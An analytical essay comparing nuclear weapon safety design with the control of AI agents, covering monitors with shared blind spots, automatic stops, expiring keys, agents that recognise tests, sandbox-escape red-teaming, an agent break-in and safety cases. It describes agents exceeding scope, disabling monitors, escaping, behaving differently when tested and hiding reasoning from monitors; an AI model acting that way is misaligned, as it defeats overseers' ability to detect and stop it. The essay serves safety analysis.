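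Monitors can also share an agent's mistakes, because many of them are AI models too. Suppose an agent acts outside its scope in one task in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of those cases. If the misses are random, one task in 100,000 goes wrong unnoticed. But suppose half of the agent's lapses come from misreading instructions, and the monitor, trained on similar text, misreads them the same way. It then misses just over half of all the lapses, and the rate rises to about one task in 2,000. A second monitor of the same kind would hardly help.

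The remedy for shared blind spots is to combine different kinds of barrier, as a warhead does with its two strong links. An unplugged network cable and a spending limit at the bank don't have a language model's blind spots, and neither depends on knowing what the agent is thinking.

### Weak links and the time it takes to stop

An agent's equivalent of a weak link is a stop that happens by default. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems halt training automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of giving the order. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an earlier rule that halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

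Whether a stop is quick enough depends on how fast agents work. At a hypothetical rate of one action every five seconds, an agent would take seven actions in 35 seconds and 360 in half an hour, and a hundred agents would take 36,000 in half an hour. The melting points that determine which parts of a burning warhead fail first do not change, but agents may get faster with each new model, so operators would have to keep checking that they can stop them in time.

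Operators could copy Livermore's combined weak and strong link by making every key expire after a minute unless the monitor renewed it. If the monitor crashed, or the agent disabled it, the agent would lose its access within a minute even if nobody noticed. This would again weaken the "always" side, because a monitor that was down 0.1% of the time would stop all legitimate work for nearly nine hours a year.

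Stopping an agent is much less serious than ruining a warhead because staff can restart the agent, so operators can tolerate far more false alarms than weapon designers could. But a weak link is trustworthy because it fails permanently. Stopping an agent achieves little if someone restarts it after a quick look, or if a copy is running on a machine the operator doesn't control.

### Tests that an agent may recognise

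Stan Spray's group burned and crushed circuits. For an AI agent, an abnormal environment might instead involve contradictory instructions, broken tools, an approver who never answers or internet access left open by mistake. AISI's simulations of Astra included some of these conditions.

A capacitor melts at the same temperature in a laboratory as in a burning aircraft, but an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose an agent would exceed its scope in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.1%. Tests can also overstate the rate if an agent misbehaves only in tests, which AISI couldn't rule out for Astra. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. This works only if recognition leaves some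 sign that testers can see.

OpenAI also tests the barriers directly by having teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes, reach the internet and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The results depend less on how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, but a model that held back would make the barriers look stronger than they are.

An agent can't hold back in a test that replays a recording of its past actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitors, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached the platform. But a replay tests only for failures that have already happened, and Sandia's engineers had to prepare for accidents nobody had seen.

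Participants in the February roundtable also called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, in ways that depend on context. Passing one set of tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in a different job. The participants favoured testing the people and the AI system together in the setting where they would work.

### Harm without a detonation

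Nuclear engineers knew what they had to prevent. Carl Walske could set a limit because a warhead either produces a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT or doesn't. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) explains why harm from AI is harder to define. Several models together might cause a catastrophe that no single one would, or one model might contribute to a catastrophe through a long chain of causes. She also found that AI companies' numerical thresholds lacked rigorous justification.

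Operators can avoid part of this problem by defining smaller events that clearly did or didn't happen, such as an agent connecting to an outside network or using a key that nobody had issued for the task. Engineers can count such events and build barriers against them without first agreeing on everything that counts as harm. The roundtable's organisers similarly advised specifying the system, its function and the human role before judging the risks.

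The one-point safety rule shows a drawback of this approach, because it set a precise limit on nuclear yield but did not cover plutonium dispersal. An agent could similarly cause harm using only permitted steps, such as by sending a misleading report from an account it is allowed to use, and no barrier would stop it. Preventing that kind of harm depends on how well developers train the model, and nuclear engineering has little to offer there.

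### Copies and successors

Like copies of an AI model, warheads of one design could share a defect, and corrosion in the W47 disabled a large part of the Polaris force. But AI agents, unlike warheads, can exchange messages, work together and be duplicated in seconds. Nobody can recall an open model the way Dick Cheney ordered the SRAM-A missile off alert bombers. Klyman and Piliero write that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training.

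Companies also replace AI agents far more quickly than militaries replace warheads. The SRAM-A's warhead was on alert for about 18 years, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of each other. Evaluators have to repeat much of their work for each new model. Quick replacement also has an advantage, because a company can retire a flawed model in weeks instead of arguing for years about a refit. Barriers outside the model can stay in place when it changes, so testers mainly need to check whether the new model can get round them.

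### Safety cases

Sandia's argument that a modern warhead is safe links isolation, the unique signal and the weak link in a clear structure. Engineers in several industries set out such arguments in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company treats a full safety case as a "north star" that it cannot yet produce, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This makes a safety case harder to establish than in aviation or nuclear power.

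According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend that developers avoid rewarding cheating, store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and use monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it. Otherwise, training could teach the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of the reasoning that monitors rely on. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or by customers, which is like having safety rules for a nuclear weapon in the factory but not on the bomber. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought full implementation would put developers "miles ahead" of where they were.

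OpenAI's guidelines have no equivalent of a melting point, which engineers can measure in advance. Fujimoto and Benz describe how nuclear inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, the SS-20, which a treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. The inspectors measured neutrons, and experts on both sides could check the results against an objective standard. No comparable measurement can yet show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

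OpenAI's limits also lack a number. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its rules for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two careful people could disagree about whether a model meets that standard. A numerical limit would not end such disagreements, since nobody could fully confirm that a weapon met Walske's limits either. But having to meet Walske's numbers exposed how little Sandia could show about its existing circuits.

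InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove their safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form of such a commitment. A developer promises particular protections if a model has a given capability, and a delay if the protections aren't ready. Altman and Brockman would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

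OpenAI's threshold requires extra protection for models above a certain capability but, unlike Walske's criteria for nuclear weapons, does not limit how often that protection can fail. An equivalent nuclear rule would require strong links in every bomb above a certain yield without setting a failure rate for them.

### Lessons from the institutions

Institutional lessons may carry over best, because they don't depend on the physics of a bomb. In an essay for the roundtable, the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda argues that some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age came mainly from misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations. He concludes that AI safety needs attention to organisations as well as alignment.

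The case for shared accident records is especially strong. Bob Peurifoy did not know about many nuclear weapon accidents because he had no access to the reports. When he took over weapon development at Sandia in 1973, he read all the known reports, was badly frightened, and required the new safety devices in every new design. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times that AI could learn from aviation, where investigators aim to find out what happened and prevent a repeat, without assigning blame. California's lawsuit shows why this will be difficult, since a company that expects its incident reports to be quoted in court has a reason to write fewer of them.

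Countries could also share incident records. Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet forces warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres, so that countries notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027, which would be a natural place to keep a shared record.

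The Drell panel's Red Teams now have a partial counterpart at OpenAI, which agreed in November 2026 to give four outside groups "deep access" to its systems, including source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These groups are more independent than the American weapon safety committees were, but OpenAI chose them. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders can also reject the recommendations of their own safety advisers, though a board committee oversees these decisions.

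Peurifoy's campaign also shows how an organisation can resist a warning from its own staff. Before Glenn Fowler wrote to the government in 1974, he and Peurifoy briefed Sandia's managers, whose reactions ranged from indifference to direct opposition. Opponents argued that asking for a refit would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money should go to research. Managers at an AI company could make each of these arguments about a deployed model. Fowler's formal letter at least made it harder for officials to later claim that nobody had warned them.

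Sandia could not withdraw a weapon, because its customers controlled the stockpile. An AI developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, and OpenAI used a similar power when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said its pause in training had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. These decisions were voluntary, and a developer in a closer race might decide differently. Altman and Brockman's proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.
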